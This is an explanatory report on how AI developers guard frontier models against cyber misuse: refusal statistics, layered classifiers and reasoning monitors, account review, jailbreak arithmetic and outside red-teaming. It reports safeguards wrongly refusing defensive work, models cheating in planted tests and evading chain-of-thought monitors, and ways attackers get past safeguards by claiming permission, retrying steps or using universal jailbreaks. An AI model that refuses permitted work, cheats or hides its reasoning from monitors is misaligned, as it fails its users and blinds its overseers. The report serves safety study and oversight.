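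When Opus 5.5 did answer a safe request, it succeeded 78.1% of the time on tasks that the researchers could check automatically, compared with 60.3% for Opus 4.8. Defenders were therefore losing access to a model that would often have done the work well.

The three open-weight models each refused between zero and ten of the 1,290 requests. They completed 62 to 68% of the safe tasks that the researchers could check, and 59 to 64% of the risky ones. They were the most useful models in the study for defenders without special access and for attackers.

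Of the closed models' refusals, 99.5% came from the providers' filters or from the provider switching to another model, not from the models themselves. Developers could therefore reduce many of these refusals by changing the filters, without retraining the main model.

Late blocks can leave honest users paying for unfinished work and let attackers keep what the model has already produced. Opus 4.8 processed an average of about 247,000 tokens, or pieces of text, before a block stopped it. In 12 cases, Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.6 Terra had already produced a working proof of concept or exploit when the block came. GPT-6 Astra's safeguards stopped nearly all the refused requests immediately.

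Honest users can't rely on explaining why they need help to get it. When the researchers added a plausible reason for the work to 50 of the tasks, it made little difference to three of the five models. Opus 5.5 answered fewer safe requests, and GPT-5.6 Terra refused fewer risky ones.

These figures are uncertain because the researchers ran each model only once. They also counted a switch to an older model as a refusal, even though the user might still have received a useful answer. Some refusals follow stated policy, since Anthropic and OpenAI deliberately restrict exploit work. In almost 18% of comparisons between two experts, one rated a proof of concept safe and the other rated it risky. A classifier trained on such judgements would reproduce some of that disagreement.

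### What defenders have run into

Two days after Fable 5 launched in June, The Context (2026) reported that the model was refusing code reviews and even requests to read a blog. Kocpc, a technology site, later described complaints from security researchers that Anthropic's models blocked defensive and investigative work. Neither report shows how common the problem was, but both fit Anthropic's account of a wide safety margin.

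The best-documented case came in July, when AI agents broke into Hugging Face. The company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that its responders had a log of more than 17,000 of the attacker's actions. They wanted a model to reconstruct what had happened, identify the stolen passwords and keys, and separate real damage from decoys.

The analysis meant sending an AI model large amounts of attack commands and malicious code. The responders first tried leading commercial models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests, so they switched to GLM-5.2 and ran it on their own computers. With AI, they finished the analysis in hours instead of the usual days. Running the model themselves also kept the attacker's data, including passwords and keys, inside the company.

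Hugging Face did not name the models that had refused, but *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, identifies them as Claude Opus and Fable. If so, the safeguards blocked work that Anthropic lists as benign, which includes log analysis, incident response and taking malicious software apart. The responders were defending against an attack, but the material they had to submit was full of the signs that a classifier is meant to detect.

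Fortune (2026) noted that the switch to a Chinese model attracted more attention than the attack. Hugging Face said the experience was not an argument against safeguards on commercial models, and it advised defenders to choose and test, before an emergency, a model they can run themselves. That is good advice for a company with suitable computers and staff who know how to run large models, but a small business or a hospital may have neither.

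The case shows that a safeguard can block a defender during an emergency, when there is little time to appeal or apply for special access. The attacker didn't have this problem, whatever model it was using. The case doesn't show how long the refusals delayed the response, or whether the delay made the damage worse.

### The case for blocking less

OpenAI argued in July that broad access to dual-use abilities did more good than harm because its models were better at finding and fixing flaws than at carrying out complete attacks on well-protected systems. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol searched widely used software for days and found promising flaws, but it could not turn them into a working exploit of critical severity. A defender could fix those flaws before an attacker learned how to use them.

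OpenAI warned that this advantage might shrink as models improved, and by September it had. GPT-6 Astra found several unknown flaws in a widely used browser and built them into a working attack in 29 hours. That attack targeted a version of the browser without some of its normal protections, but Astra adapted it to the official release in another 12 hours. Human experts supervised the test without giving Astra ideas. OpenAI at first let only a group of testers use Astra for the most advanced security work.

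The July argument therefore still applies to models that are much better at finding flaws than at exploiting them, but it is considerably weaker for Astra. It was also based on what the models could do in tests. OpenAI did not count how many flaws defenders had fixed with its models or how many attacks the same access had enabled.

Another reason to block less is that attackers can turn to open-weight models, which completed more than half of the risky tasks that the *CyberDualEval* researchers could check. For tasks like these, a block on a commercial model mainly affects people who follow the rules or can't run a model themselves. But the tasks involved known vulnerabilities, so the results are only weak evidence of how well open-weight models can find and exploit new flaws in well-protected software.

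### The case for blocking more

Attackers need only one route into a system, while defenders have to find and close all the serious ones. A model that helps both sides equally could therefore leave defenders worse off. Patches also take time to reach everyone, and attackers can study them in the meantime.

The results with level 4 proofs of concept support strict limits on help late in the process. Having a demonstration raised a model's successful exploits from 15 to 26, so help with "only reproducing the bug" can amount to most of an attack. OpenAI also worries about users who split an attack into steps that its rules would allow individually, much as the espionage group that used Claude did.

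However, the same imbalance is a reason to give defenders more help. Saebo and colleagues argue that capable models could do some of the expert work that security teams have never had enough people to do. A tool that checks quickly greatly helps defenders who have to check everything, provided they can also fix what it finds.

Blocking is most justified when a task produces something close to a working attack and no other available tool can do it. It is least justified for tasks such as reading the logs of a past attack, where the answer gives an intruder little help and a refusal can delay the defender's response. Requests for proofs of concept are harder to judge, because defenders often need one to decide which flaws to fix first. The user's identity and authorisation matter most for these requests, and both companies offer more of this help to organisations they have vetted.

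## How the layers of safeguards work

In July 2026 OpenAI publicly described the safeguards around GPT-5.6 but left out details that would help an attacker. The August versions covered in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) use the same safeguards. OpenAI combines several imperfect safeguards so that an attacker who gets past one will probably run into another, an approach security engineers call defence in depth.

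Suppose a user with an ordinary account gives GPT-5.6 Sol the source code of a popular file-sharing program. The user asks the model to search the code for as long as it takes and combine any flaws into a working attack, and says the program's maker has approved the work. OpenAI reserves large automated searches and exploit chaining for people in its trusted access programme, so the safeguards should stop this request.

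### The model's own refusals

The innermost layer is the model. OpenAI trains GPT-5.6 to refuse requests that break its policies and to resist jailbreaks. The model processes the whole conversation and responds with an answer, a refusal, or something in between, such as general advice. But it cannot verify that the program's maker gave the user permission, and most of the attackers in the Talos logs got past safeguards by claiming permission.

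OpenAI tests this layer with the others switched off. In one test, simulated attackers hold long conversations with the model and change tactics based on its answers. The model passes only if it gives no harmful help in any attempt, so the test gets harder with more attempts. GPT-5.6 Sol did about as well as GPT-5.5, which suggests that most of the extra protection OpenAI introduced in July came from the layers around the model.

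On the most advanced requests, though, the model's refusals alone can be almost enough. Kelly, on the software company Waxell's blog, reports OpenAI's results for a set of requests that includes building exploit chains and getting around login checks. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them with its standard safeguards and 2.0% without the system-level ones. A specialised version, which OpenAI trained to do such work better and refuse it less, completed 95.0%.

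In *CyberDualEval*, by contrast, almost none of the closed models' refusals came from the models themselves. Both findings can be true, because when a filter acts first, testers can't tell whether the model would have refused.

Trained refusals can also weaken when developers update a model, even if no one attacks it. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) gives an example from biology. An early version of the model, tested with its biology classifiers disabled, rarely refused requests about evading biological screening, although an earlier model, GPT-6 Astra, had refused such requests under similar conditions. SecureBio reported the problem, and OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request. The versions with full production safeguards had refused throughout, which shows how one layer can cover for a weakness in another.

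Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI also saw jailbreak resistance fall in both GPT-6.2 models and adjusted which high-risk requests the models refuse.

### Classifiers that read the model's activations

As a model works, it computes many intermediate values, called activations, which represent what it has read and what it may write next. A developer can train a system, called an activation classifier, to recognise patterns in these values that tend to accompany harmful content. OpenAI introduced such classifiers with GPT-5.6 Sol and the cheaper GPT-5.6 Terra, and uses them where it considers the risk higher.

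If a suspicious pattern appears while Sol is working on the file-sharing program, the system pauses the text reaching the user. A separate check then assesses whether the content is harmful. If it is, the system stops the answer; otherwise the text resumes. A false alarm at this stage delays an honest user's answer rather than blocking it, so OpenAI can make the classifier fairly sensitive.

Activation classifiers may also help detect disguised requests. Odd wording can fool a system that reads only the text, but the model still has to infer what the user wants before it can help, and its activations may contain traces of that inference. The size of this advantage is hard to judge because OpenAI reports results for its monitoring system as a whole.

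This kind of classifier can miss harmful work that produces activation patterns unlike those in its training examples. Activations also differ between models, so OpenAI has to train and tune a separate classifier for each one. GPT-5.6 Luna, the cheapest model in the family, has no such classifier. A block can also come too late, as it sometimes did with Terra in *CyberDualEval*.

### The topic classifier and the reasoning monitor

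OpenAI also scans the messages in every conversation in two stages. First, a fast topic classifier checks whether a message is about cybersecurity, or about biology and chemistry. On Sol and Terra, OpenAI runs both a classifier that reads activations and an updated version of its older classifier, and a flag from any classifier sends the content to the second stage. Luna has only the older kind.

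The topic classifier sorts messages by subject, so it should flag both the request about the file-sharing program and a student's question about how passwords work. The second stage then assesses how dangerous the flagged messages are.

That second stage is a language model that OpenAI calls a safety reasoner. It compares the flagged content with OpenAI's list of threats to work out which category, if any, the content belongs to, and blocks it if the category is high risk. It should allow an explanation of one function in the file-sharing program, but block a plan that links several flaws into an attack unless the user belongs to the trusted access programme. Users in the programme are still monitored.

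Running the slower safety reasoner on every message would take a lot of computing power, so it runs only on messages that the topic classifier passes on. This means it never checks a dangerous message that the classifier misses. If the classifier passed on 95% of dangerous messages and the reasoner recognised 85% of those, for example, the two together would catch about 81%.

The safety reasoner can also misclassify the content it checks. It can't verify a claim of permission any better than the main model can, and a step in an attack may look like ordinary programming. Users can sometimes trick the monitors too by prompting the model in unusual ways, as Anthropic acknowledges about its own classifiers.

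### How much the monitors catch

OpenAI measured the two-stage system's recall, the share of truly dangerous cases that it catches, on a deliberately difficult set of examples:

| Field | Requests | Answers | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | 74.9% | 79.8% | 80.6% |
| Biology | 87.7% | 89.7% | 94.8% |

The system therefore missed about one in five dangerous cybersecurity cases, compared with about one in twenty in biology. This is consistent with dual-use security work being hard to judge from its text.

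These figures come from a test set that OpenAI built from borderline and plausibly dangerous conversations with real users, cases its investigators particularly wanted the system to catch, and artificial examples of behaviour it had not yet seen in use. Outside experts and OpenAI employees checked the examples. Ordinary traffic contains many easier cases, such as a blunt request for ransomware, and the main model would refuse some of the requests that the monitors missed. The figures therefore do not mean that one in five malicious requests to ChatGPT gets an answer.

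The recall could also be lower in practice, because a fixed set of examples can't show how the monitors would do against someone who keeps rewriting a prompt until it works. Recall doesn't measure false positives, so a system that blocked everything would score 100%.

The cybersecurity figures suggest that combining layers can add less protection than expected. OpenAI does not explain exactly how it calculates the overall figure, but it is higher than the figure for either check alone, as one would expect if the system gets credit for catching either the request or the answer. If the two checks covered the same cases and made unrelated mistakes, together they would miss 25.1% of 20.2%, or about 5%, and catch 95%. The actual figure is 80.6%, barely better than checking the answers alone. If the overall figure does count a catch by either check, most cases that get past one also get past the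 other.

### Review of the account

Suppose the monitors block the request about the file-sharing program, and the user rewords it 30 times over a weekend. Any one attempt might be ambiguous, but together they look much more like an effort to get past the safeguards.

OpenAI combines signals from an account's behaviour to estimate how likely the user is to misuse the model. For cybersecurity, these can include repeated attempts to chain exploits or to search for vulnerabilities on a large scale. An account that reaches a set level of risk may get a deeper automated review and, in some cases, a human review. OpenAI can then monitor the account more closely, apply stricter blocks, invite the user to apply for trusted access, withdraw the most advanced cyber abilities, or suspend or ban the account.

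Many people use OpenAI's models through a product made by another company, which is OpenAI's direct customer. That company can attach an identifier for the user to each request. OpenAI can then act against one abusive user without cutting off everyone else who uses the product.

Account review can connect steps that looked harmless separately, but often only after the model has given some help. It also works poorly if the attacker spreads the work over many accounts or uses someone else's account, as the hacker with the stolen access keys did.

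OpenAI describes enforcement against accounts as a coarse tool and expects it to flag some valuable defensive work.

### What OpenAI changed for its Critical models

OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra stronger training against jailbreaks. It then tested Astra on a fixed set of prompts that other AI models had written to defeat earlier GPT models, so the earlier models' low scores are partly a result of how OpenAI made the test. Half the prompts came from an attacking model that OpenAI had not used in training, so Astra's high scores suggest that it learned to resist more than one familiar attacker. Astra also did better than earlier models on the test with long, adaptive conversations.

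A high refusal score can still be misleading. GPT-6 Luna also improved on earlier models, but OpenAI cautions that some of its higher scores may come from a tendency to refuse more requests of all kinds, including legitimate ones.

OpenAI trained Astra itself to apply the stricter setting for higher-risk accounts, which connects the outermost layer to the innermost one. Both the model and the monitor would then be stricter with the user making a thirty-first attempt.

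OpenAI has also begun monitoring all of Astra's use of outside tools for harmful actions that nobody asked for. This guards against the model rather than the user, and it takes significant computing power. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes such monitoring as part of a longer series of protections that begins with isolated test environments during research and continues after release.

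Some of this monitoring relies on the chain of thought, the text in which a model reasons before acting. That text is becoming less dependable. OpenAI tested whether its models could follow instructions about how to write their reasoning, such as alternating capital and lowercase letters. When the reasoning was roughly a thousand tokens long, Astra followed the instruction 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A model with this much control over its reasoning could in principle hide incriminating thoughts, and Astra evaded the monitors in some adversarial tests.

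According to Mowshowitz, GPT-6.2 Astra is even better at evading this kind of monitoring in some tests. OpenAI gets better results when the monitor can also see the model's actions. In a test with a planted opportunity to cheat, a monitor with the full record caught every case in which GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6 Sol cheated. These findings mainly concern models that misbehave on their own, but a developer that tries to stop human attackers by reading a model's reasoning would have the same problem.

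### Anthropic's fallback to a weaker model

Anthropic's safeguards for Claude Fable 5 have much the same structure as OpenAI's. Anthropic trains the model to refuse dangerous requests, runs classifiers on requests and answers, and looks for patterns of misuse afterwards. The main difference is that Anthropic automatically moves a blocked request to Claude Opus 4.8 and tells the user, while OpenAI leaves it to the user to retry.

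The fallback makes mistakes less disruptive, which partly offsets Anthropic's wide safety margin. In a long task, though, a defender may lose access to the stronger model just when the work becomes difficult.

An attacker may also get an answer from Opus 4.8, but that is less of a concern if the weaker model can't do the dangerous part of the work. The switch may not hinder an attacker at all on easy tasks, since Opus 4.8 can do them too. The classifiers on Fable 5 therefore mainly limit how much skill a suspicious user can access.

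Telling users about the switch also lets attackers know that a classifier has reacted, so they can try different wording. If Anthropic switched models silently, attackers would learn less from each attempt, but honest users wouldn't know why the answers had become worse.

### Removing attack material before training

A developer that publishes a model's parameters gives up most of these layers, but it can still leave attack material out of the training data.

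Moonshot did this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it released in October 2026. According to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026), removing the material cut the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, which doubled its failure rate. The filtered model was still much better at hacking than its predecessor, which had scored 33%.

The modest effect is unsurprising because much of hacking is reading code closely and working out how it could fail, which a model can learn from ordinary programming material. Removing all such material would also make the model worse at writing and repairing software.

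Moonshot published the model's parameters on 4 November (Sebastian Raschka, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, 2026). The filtering still matters after that date because training away the model's refusals unlocks only the ability it already has. To restore the missing knowledge, an attacker would have to collect attack material and either train the model on it or supply it with each request. A well-funded group could do this, but it would take more skill and effort than removing the refusals.

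Because filtering is permanent, it also withholds the ability from defenders. OpenAI can loosen its monitors for a hospital's security team, but Moonshot can't restore the missing training for defenders without giving it to everyone else. A developer of a closed model has less reason to accept that loss, because it can keep the ability and restrict who uses it.

### Why long attacks are harder to jailbreak

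OpenAI worries more about universal jailbreaks than about ones that work for a single task, because it expects serious attacks to take many exchanges with the model. An attacker who needs a new jailbreak for each exchange should make slow progress and get worse results. OpenAI is most concerned about break-ins at industrial control systems, exploits that spread by themselves through widely used software, and multibillion-dollar attacks on international banking.

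Suppose an attack takes n steps, and the safeguards stop each step with probability p, independently of the others. If one block ends the attack, the chance of finishing is (1 − p)^n. With p = 0.05 and n = 100, this is 0.95^100, or about 0.6%, so the safeguards would stop more than 99% of attacks even though they miss 95% of individual steps.

The result depends heavily on the number of steps. An attack with 20 steps would succeed about 36% of the time. Each point where the safeguards can intervene counts as a step, so there may be far more steps than user prompts, since an agent can take hundreds of actions after a single instruction. But a more capable model may need fewer actions to do the same work.

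Many of the steps will also look harmless. If the safeguards had a 5% chance of stopping each of five steps out of the 100, and no chance of stopping the other 95, the attack would succeed about 77% of the time. An attacker can also do a blocked step by hand or give it to another model.

The assumption that one block ends the attack is even weaker. If an attacker gets two independent tries at each step, the chance of failing a given step is 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25%, and the chance of completing all 100 steps is 0.9975^100, or about 78%. An attacker who kept trying until every step worked would be blocked only about five times.

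OpenAI argues that needing a separate jailbreak for each turn makes the attacker's effort grow exponentially with the number of turns. That is right if each block sends the attacker back to the beginning. With a 5% chance of a block at each step, finishing a 100-step attack would then take about 169 attempts on average. If the attacker can simply retry the blocked step, the effort grows only in proportion to the number of steps, and the attacker would hit about five blocks on average. The argument therefore depends on account review to stop attackers who keep retrying. OpenAI would have to act after about five blocks, but an honest researcher might easily run into that many.

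### When one jailbreak works at every step

A universal jailbreak breaks the assumption that the steps are independent. If a prompt gets the first dangerous step past the safeguards, it will probably work for the next one too, so the attacker doesn't have to get lucky separately on each of 100 steps.

Suppose an attacker has a 10% chance of finding a universal jailbreak, one that works at every step, and otherwise has the original 0.6% chance of success. The overall chance of success is 0.1 + (0.9 × 0.006), or about 10.5%. Raising the chance of stopping each ordinary step from 5% to 50% would lower this only to about 10%, because nearly all the risk comes from the universal jailbreak.

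OpenAI found such a jailbreak in its own automated testing and tried it on CyberGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks that can take hundreds of actions each. With the blocks switched off, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 83.0% of the tasks using the jailbreak and 83.6% without it. The jailbreak therefore barely reduced the model's skill, contrary to the hope that getting past the safeguards would also make the model less useful. With the blocks on, the jailbroken model solved 10% of the tasks before OpenAI strengthened the safeguards against that jailbreak, and none afterwards.

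If the steps were independent, an attacker would need to get each of 200 actions past the safeguards almost 99% of the time to finish that 10% of tasks. More likely, the jailbreak worked almost all the way through some tasks and failed early in others.

The many-steps argument is therefore a good reason for developers to fix universal jailbreaks before narrow ones, but it can't show that a system is safe. Because a universal jailbreak has to get past every layer, it also matters how often the layers fail on the same requests. For biology, OpenAI trains the model's refusals separately from its classifiers to make such shared failures less likely. The cybersecurity recall figures suggest that the checks on requests and answers still miss many of the same cases.

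## How outside specialists test the safeguards

OpenAI also had outsiders attack GPT-5.6's safeguards before it released the model. Four private red-teaming organisations began on 3 June 2026 and tested for more than a month, using human experts and automated methods. The UK's AISI ran several rounds of its own. In tests like these, called engagements, specialists have permission to do things that would normally get an account banned.

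### Agreeing on what counts as a jailbreak

Before testing starts, the developer and the outside testers need to agree on a list of things the model must not do and rules for grading its answers. Suppose a tester gets the model to explain in general terms how attackers break into industrial control systems. A textbook might contain the same explanation, so the developer could reasonably call it harmless. Step-by-step help with attacking a particular system would be a serious failure. Without agreed rules, the two sides could argue over every result between these extremes.

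For GPT-5.6, OpenAI used separate grading rules for cybersecurity and biology. An attack counted as a universal jailbreak only if it produced forbidden output on several different examples. OpenAI then tested the jailbreaks that met this standard on the longer tasks in CyberGym and ExploitBench, and gave the highest priority to blocking those that still worked.

By September, when outside specialists tested GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI was judging a jailbreak's severity first by how much forbidden behaviour it unlocked, and then by how much of the model's skill remained. OpenAI screened jailbreaks on a small part of ExploitBench and used the full benchmark to rate their severity. Screening saves time, but it could miss a jailbreak that fails on the small sample but would have worked on other tasks.

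### What grey-box access adds

An ordinary user whose request fails usually can't tell which layer of the safeguards stopped it. Grey-box access shows testers part of how the safeguards work that an ordinary attacker would not see. The private organisations testing GPT-5.6 used a connection that behaved like the public product but also showed them the safety reasoner's chain of thought and the classifiers' labels as they worked. AISI saw these too, along with the exact wording of the policies that the safeguards enforce.

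Testers can need far fewer attempts if they can see which check blocked a request. As a simplified example, suppose a request has to get past three checks, and one rewording in 20 gets past any given check, independently of the others. A tester who sees only that the request failed needs about 20 × 20 × 20, or 8,000, attempts on average to get past all three at once. A tester who can see which check blocked it can work on them one at a time, which takes about 20 + 20 + 20, or 60, attempts, provided the successful changes still work when combined.

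The real advantage is probably smaller because GPT-5.6's monitors seem to miss many of the same cases, so a wording that gets past one check is more likely to get past the next. But the example shows why testers who can see inside a system can search it in weeks, while an outsider might need much longer.

Anthropic had already given government testers similar access in 2025. According to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the testers received versions of its models ranging from completely unprotected to fully protected, so they could develop an attack on an easy version and then adapt it to harder ones. They also received descriptions of known weaknesses, lists of specific forbidden requests, and the classifiers' scores. A score is more useful to a tester than a block alone because it shows whether a change brought the attack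 closer to working. In *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*, the AI Security Institute, one of the testers, credits Anthropic and OpenAI with providing the non-public tools and details that the work required.

For the same reasons, the time testers need is a poor guide to how long an outsider would need. In the simplified example, the outsider would fail 7,999 times before succeeding, and on a public product each failure could count against the account. When AISI tested OpenAI's biology safeguards in 2025, OpenAI had switched off account bans for the testers. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that by the end of that work, finding a universal jailbreak took sophisticated techniques and set off many warnings. An attacker trying the same thing would probably have lost the account before finding one.

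That is only partly reassuring. An attacker can spread attempts over many accounts or use stolen ones, and has no deadline. More importantly, grey-box access helps people find a jailbreak, but using one may not require it. If a finished jailbreak leaked from a test, anyone with an ordinary account could try it.

Differences in access also make it hard to compare results across models. OpenAI describes the private testers' access to Astra as "controlled" and says it included feedback on which stage of the safeguards had blocked a request. Its account does not mention the monitor's reasoning, which testers of GPT-5.6 could read. If Astra's testers had less information, that would partly explain any better result for Astra.

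### From a private report to a fix

When testers find a jailbreak, they report it to the developer in confidence. OpenAI asks them to submit the full record of the attack so its staff can reproduce it. Models can respond differently to the same prompt, so the developer needs to know whether a jailbreak works reliably or worked once by luck. Reproducing it also shows which safeguards failed.

The most detailed public account of what happens next comes from AISI's 2025 work on biology. AISI and OpenAI met about once a week from May until the release of GPT-5 in August, and the testers wrote more than a dozen detailed reports on their findings. OpenAI fixed some problems by changing the product's software, some by changing how it enforced its policies, and some by retraining classifiers. In several cases, harmful material could enter or leave the product without any moderation system checking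 it. Better classifiers would not have closed these gaps, which testers could find only by attacking the whole product.

After government testers found one sophisticated universal jailbreak, Anthropic restructured its safeguards to address the underlying weakness instead of blocking that one attack. Anthropic and the testers were in daily contact during the most important periods, and such frequent contact makes these changes easier to test quickly.

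The developer then has to test again to check that the original jailbreak and slightly altered versions of it now fail, since an attacker will try those versions next. It also has to check how much harmless work the fix blocks. The classifier that Anthropic added to Fable 5 blocked some harmless work as a side effect.

Conventional software flaws are often easier to fix. In July 2025, CAISI, the US counterpart of AISI, looked for weaknesses in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. It found two flaws that it at first thought attackers couldn't use, but later combined them with an attack on the AI agent itself that succeeded about half the time. A skilled attacker could have taken control of the computers the agent was using and impersonated the user on other websites. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day.

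Developers can rarely be confident that they have finished fixing a jailbreak. OpenAI says it addressed all the private testers' findings before GPT-5.6's launch. AISI found universal jailbreaks in every round of testing. OpenAI worked to reproduce and block those specific jailbreaks, but AISI expected further testing to turn up similar ones. A fix therefore removes a known way past the safeguards and makes the next one harder to find, but many more may remain.

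### Bounties, contests and independent researchers

Developers also invite reports from a wider group. When Anthropic restored access to Fable 5 in July 2026, it launched a programme for reporting possible cyber jailbreaks through HackerOne, a company that connects security researchers with organisations that want their systems tested. Anthropic also said it was creating a team to watch the most important reporting channels around the clock, which could keep a universal jailbreak reported on a Friday night from remaining usable all weekend.

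Anthropic also has a broader bounty programme for safety flaws in its models, but the programme is harder to join. Anthropic reviews applications before inviting participants, who must sign a non-disclosure agreement that limits what they can say in public. In an earlier round, Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a new universal jailbreak and let participants test unreleased safeguards.

Other companies organise contests. Kahn (2026) reported in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* that Gray Swan, an AI security company, relaunched its public red-teaming arena in October with $300,000 in prizes for ways to jailbreak leading companies' models.

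Anthropic says public bounties draw many varied reports from a large pool of people, while expert teams are better at finding subtle attacks that require deep technical knowledge. Bounty hunters who test the public product also work under conditions much closer to an attacker's. Their results are a better guide to how long an outsider would need to get past the safeguards, as long as the developer publishes how many people tried and for how long.

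Researchers who find a jailbreak without any agreement with the developer have to decide what to do with it. When security researchers find a software flaw, they customarily tell the maker privately, allow time for a repair, and then publish. In September 2025 the AI Security Institute and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre explored how far such practices could apply to AI safeguards.

The custom of publishing software flaws after they are fixed suits jailbreaks less well. Publishing a flaw does little harm once customers have installed the patch, but a jailbreak may still work in a slightly different form after the developer has blocked the original. It may also work on other companies' models, and those companies may not know about it. If a researcher tells only one developer, the others remain exposed, but publishing the method to warn them would also inform attackers.

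There are still good reasons to publish. Other researchers can check the finding, developers who never received a private report can protect their models, and customers can learn that a company's assurances were too strong. In February 2026, AISI published research on an automated way of generating universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems, but it shares much of its other work only with certain companies and government agencies.

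Researchers can often withhold the prompts and still get most of the benefit of publishing if they report who tested which safeguards, how much effort it took and what the model then did. They may even need to withhold the model's name for a time. The New York Times withheld the name of a chatbot after its reporters watched AISI's red team get it to give instructions for making anthrax, according to The Star's version of the article, *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*.

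### Testing by governments before release

Governments can offer knowledge that private testers often lack, such as intelligence about how hostile states operate. The British and American governments test leading models' safeguards through voluntary agreements with developers.

Britain's AISI had about 100 staff in May 2026 and £360 million in government backing. CAISI, its US counterpart, was due to receive only about $10 million that year. AISI's figure may cover several years, so the difference in annual budgets is probably smaller than it looks. But a thorough engagement can take weeks of specialist work for a single model, and OpenAI and Anthropic are based in the United States.

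President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), set out a larger role for the US government. The administration had abruptly postponed a nearly identical draft in late May, according to *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026).

The order gave federal agencies 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring how good AI models are at cyber operations. After consulting other officials, the director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to be "covered frontier models". The agencies also had to design a voluntary arrangement for developers to give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. Developers and the government would choose those partners together to strengthen the security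 of critical infrastructure.

The White House order states that this part does not authorise compulsory licensing or approval of new models, so a developer could decline to take part and release its model anyway. Thirty days is also short for several rounds of testing and repair, since the private tests of GPT-5.6 lasted longer. Testing could continue while only trusted partners have the model, but the order doesn't require it.

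Another gap is that the order provides for measuring what models can do but does not mention testing the safeguards that are supposed to keep attackers from using those abilities. A model could show strong abilities in the classified tests and then be released to the public with weak safeguards, even if the developer followed the order in full.

Anthropic made further-reaching promises on 30 June, as it prepared to bring back Fable 5, which it had suspended after the US government imposed export controls. For models that substantially advance abilities relevant to national security, Anthropic said it would give government partners early access to both the models and their safeguards, so that they could test both before a broad release. It also promised computing power for these tests and technical staff to work alongside the government's evaluators.

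Anthropic also said it would quickly tell the government about significant jailbreaks and share the safeguards it builds in response, so that officials can test those too. It agreed to join a clearinghouse that the June order created to coordinate how software flaws are found and patches are distributed. These commitments are voluntary and cover only one company, although Anthropic argues that governments should write such rules into law and apply them equally to all leading developers.

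OpenAI promised in August to work with government agencies and safety organisations to test Astra's capabilities, which is separate from testing its safeguards. OpenAI's account of Astra's jailbreak testing mentions no round with AISI or CAISI. AISI's several rounds on GPT-5.6 had found problems that remained after OpenAI's own extensive search, so a similar test would have been especially useful for Astra, the first model rated Critical.

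California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish a safety framework. When they release a new frontier model, they must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and describe how much outside evaluators took part. The law as signed does not require an outside audit, so a developer can comply by reporting that outsiders did very little. Developers may also remove details to protect trade secrets, public safety or their own security.

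### How far to trust the results

Developers usually choose their own testers, which is a weakness. A private firm that depends on a developer for future work has a reason not to embarrass it, and a developer can stop inviting a firm that finds too much. In its account of the GPT-5.6 tests, OpenAI doesn't name the four private organisations or explain how it pays them, so readers can't judge how independent they are.

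OpenAI replies that long relationships make the testing better. Testers who return for each launch already know its policies and safeguards, and can build on attacks they developed earlier. This is plausible, since a newcomer might spend much of a month learning how the system works. But returning testers can also miss new kinds of attack if they keep using methods that worked before. The best arrangement would probably combine returning testers with some new ones at each launch.

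Government testers have less reason to please a developer. AISI has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested, and its co-founder Ian Hogarth sold his stake in Anthropic to avoid a conflict of interest. OpenAI published AISI's warning that more jailbreaks of GPT-5.6 were likely, even though this was unwelcome news at a launch. But AISI has no regulatory power, according to The Star, and companies don't tell it how they build and train their leading models, so it can test only what a developer agrees to show it.

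The developer may also supply the test questions. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that when AISI tested the safeguards on GPT-5.5, it found a universal jailbreak that worked on every malicious cyber request in a set provided by OpenAI. A developer could choose requests that its safeguards handle well, or leave out a type of attack it had not thought of.

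It is practical for the developer to choose the test questions, because a jailbreak is a way past a particular company's rules, and that company knows best what its rules forbid. The developer's choice could make the model look safer than it is, but this is a much bigger problem when testers find no jailbreak, since the questions may have been too easy or too narrow. If testers get past the safeguards on the developer's own questions, the choice of questions can't have helped the model much.

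Testers can reduce this problem by adding tasks that the developer did not choose. In the GPT-5.6 tests, AISI also tried its jailbreaks on public benchmarks of offensive cybersecurity, and the jailbroken model seemed to keep its abilities. The choice of attacks also matters. In November 2026, AISI published a case study showing that this choice can make tests of AI monitors misleading.

The public also sees only part of the evidence. OpenAI bases its release decisions on an internal safeguards report and publishes a summary without the details that could help attackers. The two governments reveal little as well. When NIST, the US standards agency that includes CAISI, described the 2025 work with OpenAI and Anthropic, it referred readers to the companies' posts for the specific improvements, as did AISI.

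Keeping working jailbreaks secret is justified, particularly when a fix may not stop every variation, but some outside specialists can still check a company's claims about its safeguards. In 2025 Anthropic gave trusted government testers its internal safeguards reports, so they could use their expertise to check its reasoning without the details becoming public.

Developers could also publish more without giving attackers anything useful. OpenAI reported in 2025 that its biology safeguards had gone through more than 5,000 hours of testing in three campaigns. OpenAI's account of the private GPT-5.6 tests gives neither the hours nor the number of jailbreaks found. Those figures would help readers tell a month of intensive work by a large team from a few days' work spread over a month, and they would not help anyone repeat an attack.

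## How long the safeguards have held against testers

In 2025 the AI Security Institute (AISI) compared two models released six months apart and found that a universal jailbreak for biological misuse took about 40 times as much expert time to find in the newer one. That ratio alone doesn't show how strong the newer safeguards were, because it also depends on how weak the older ones were. If the first jailbreak took ten minutes, the second took less than seven hours, which an attacker could work in a single day.

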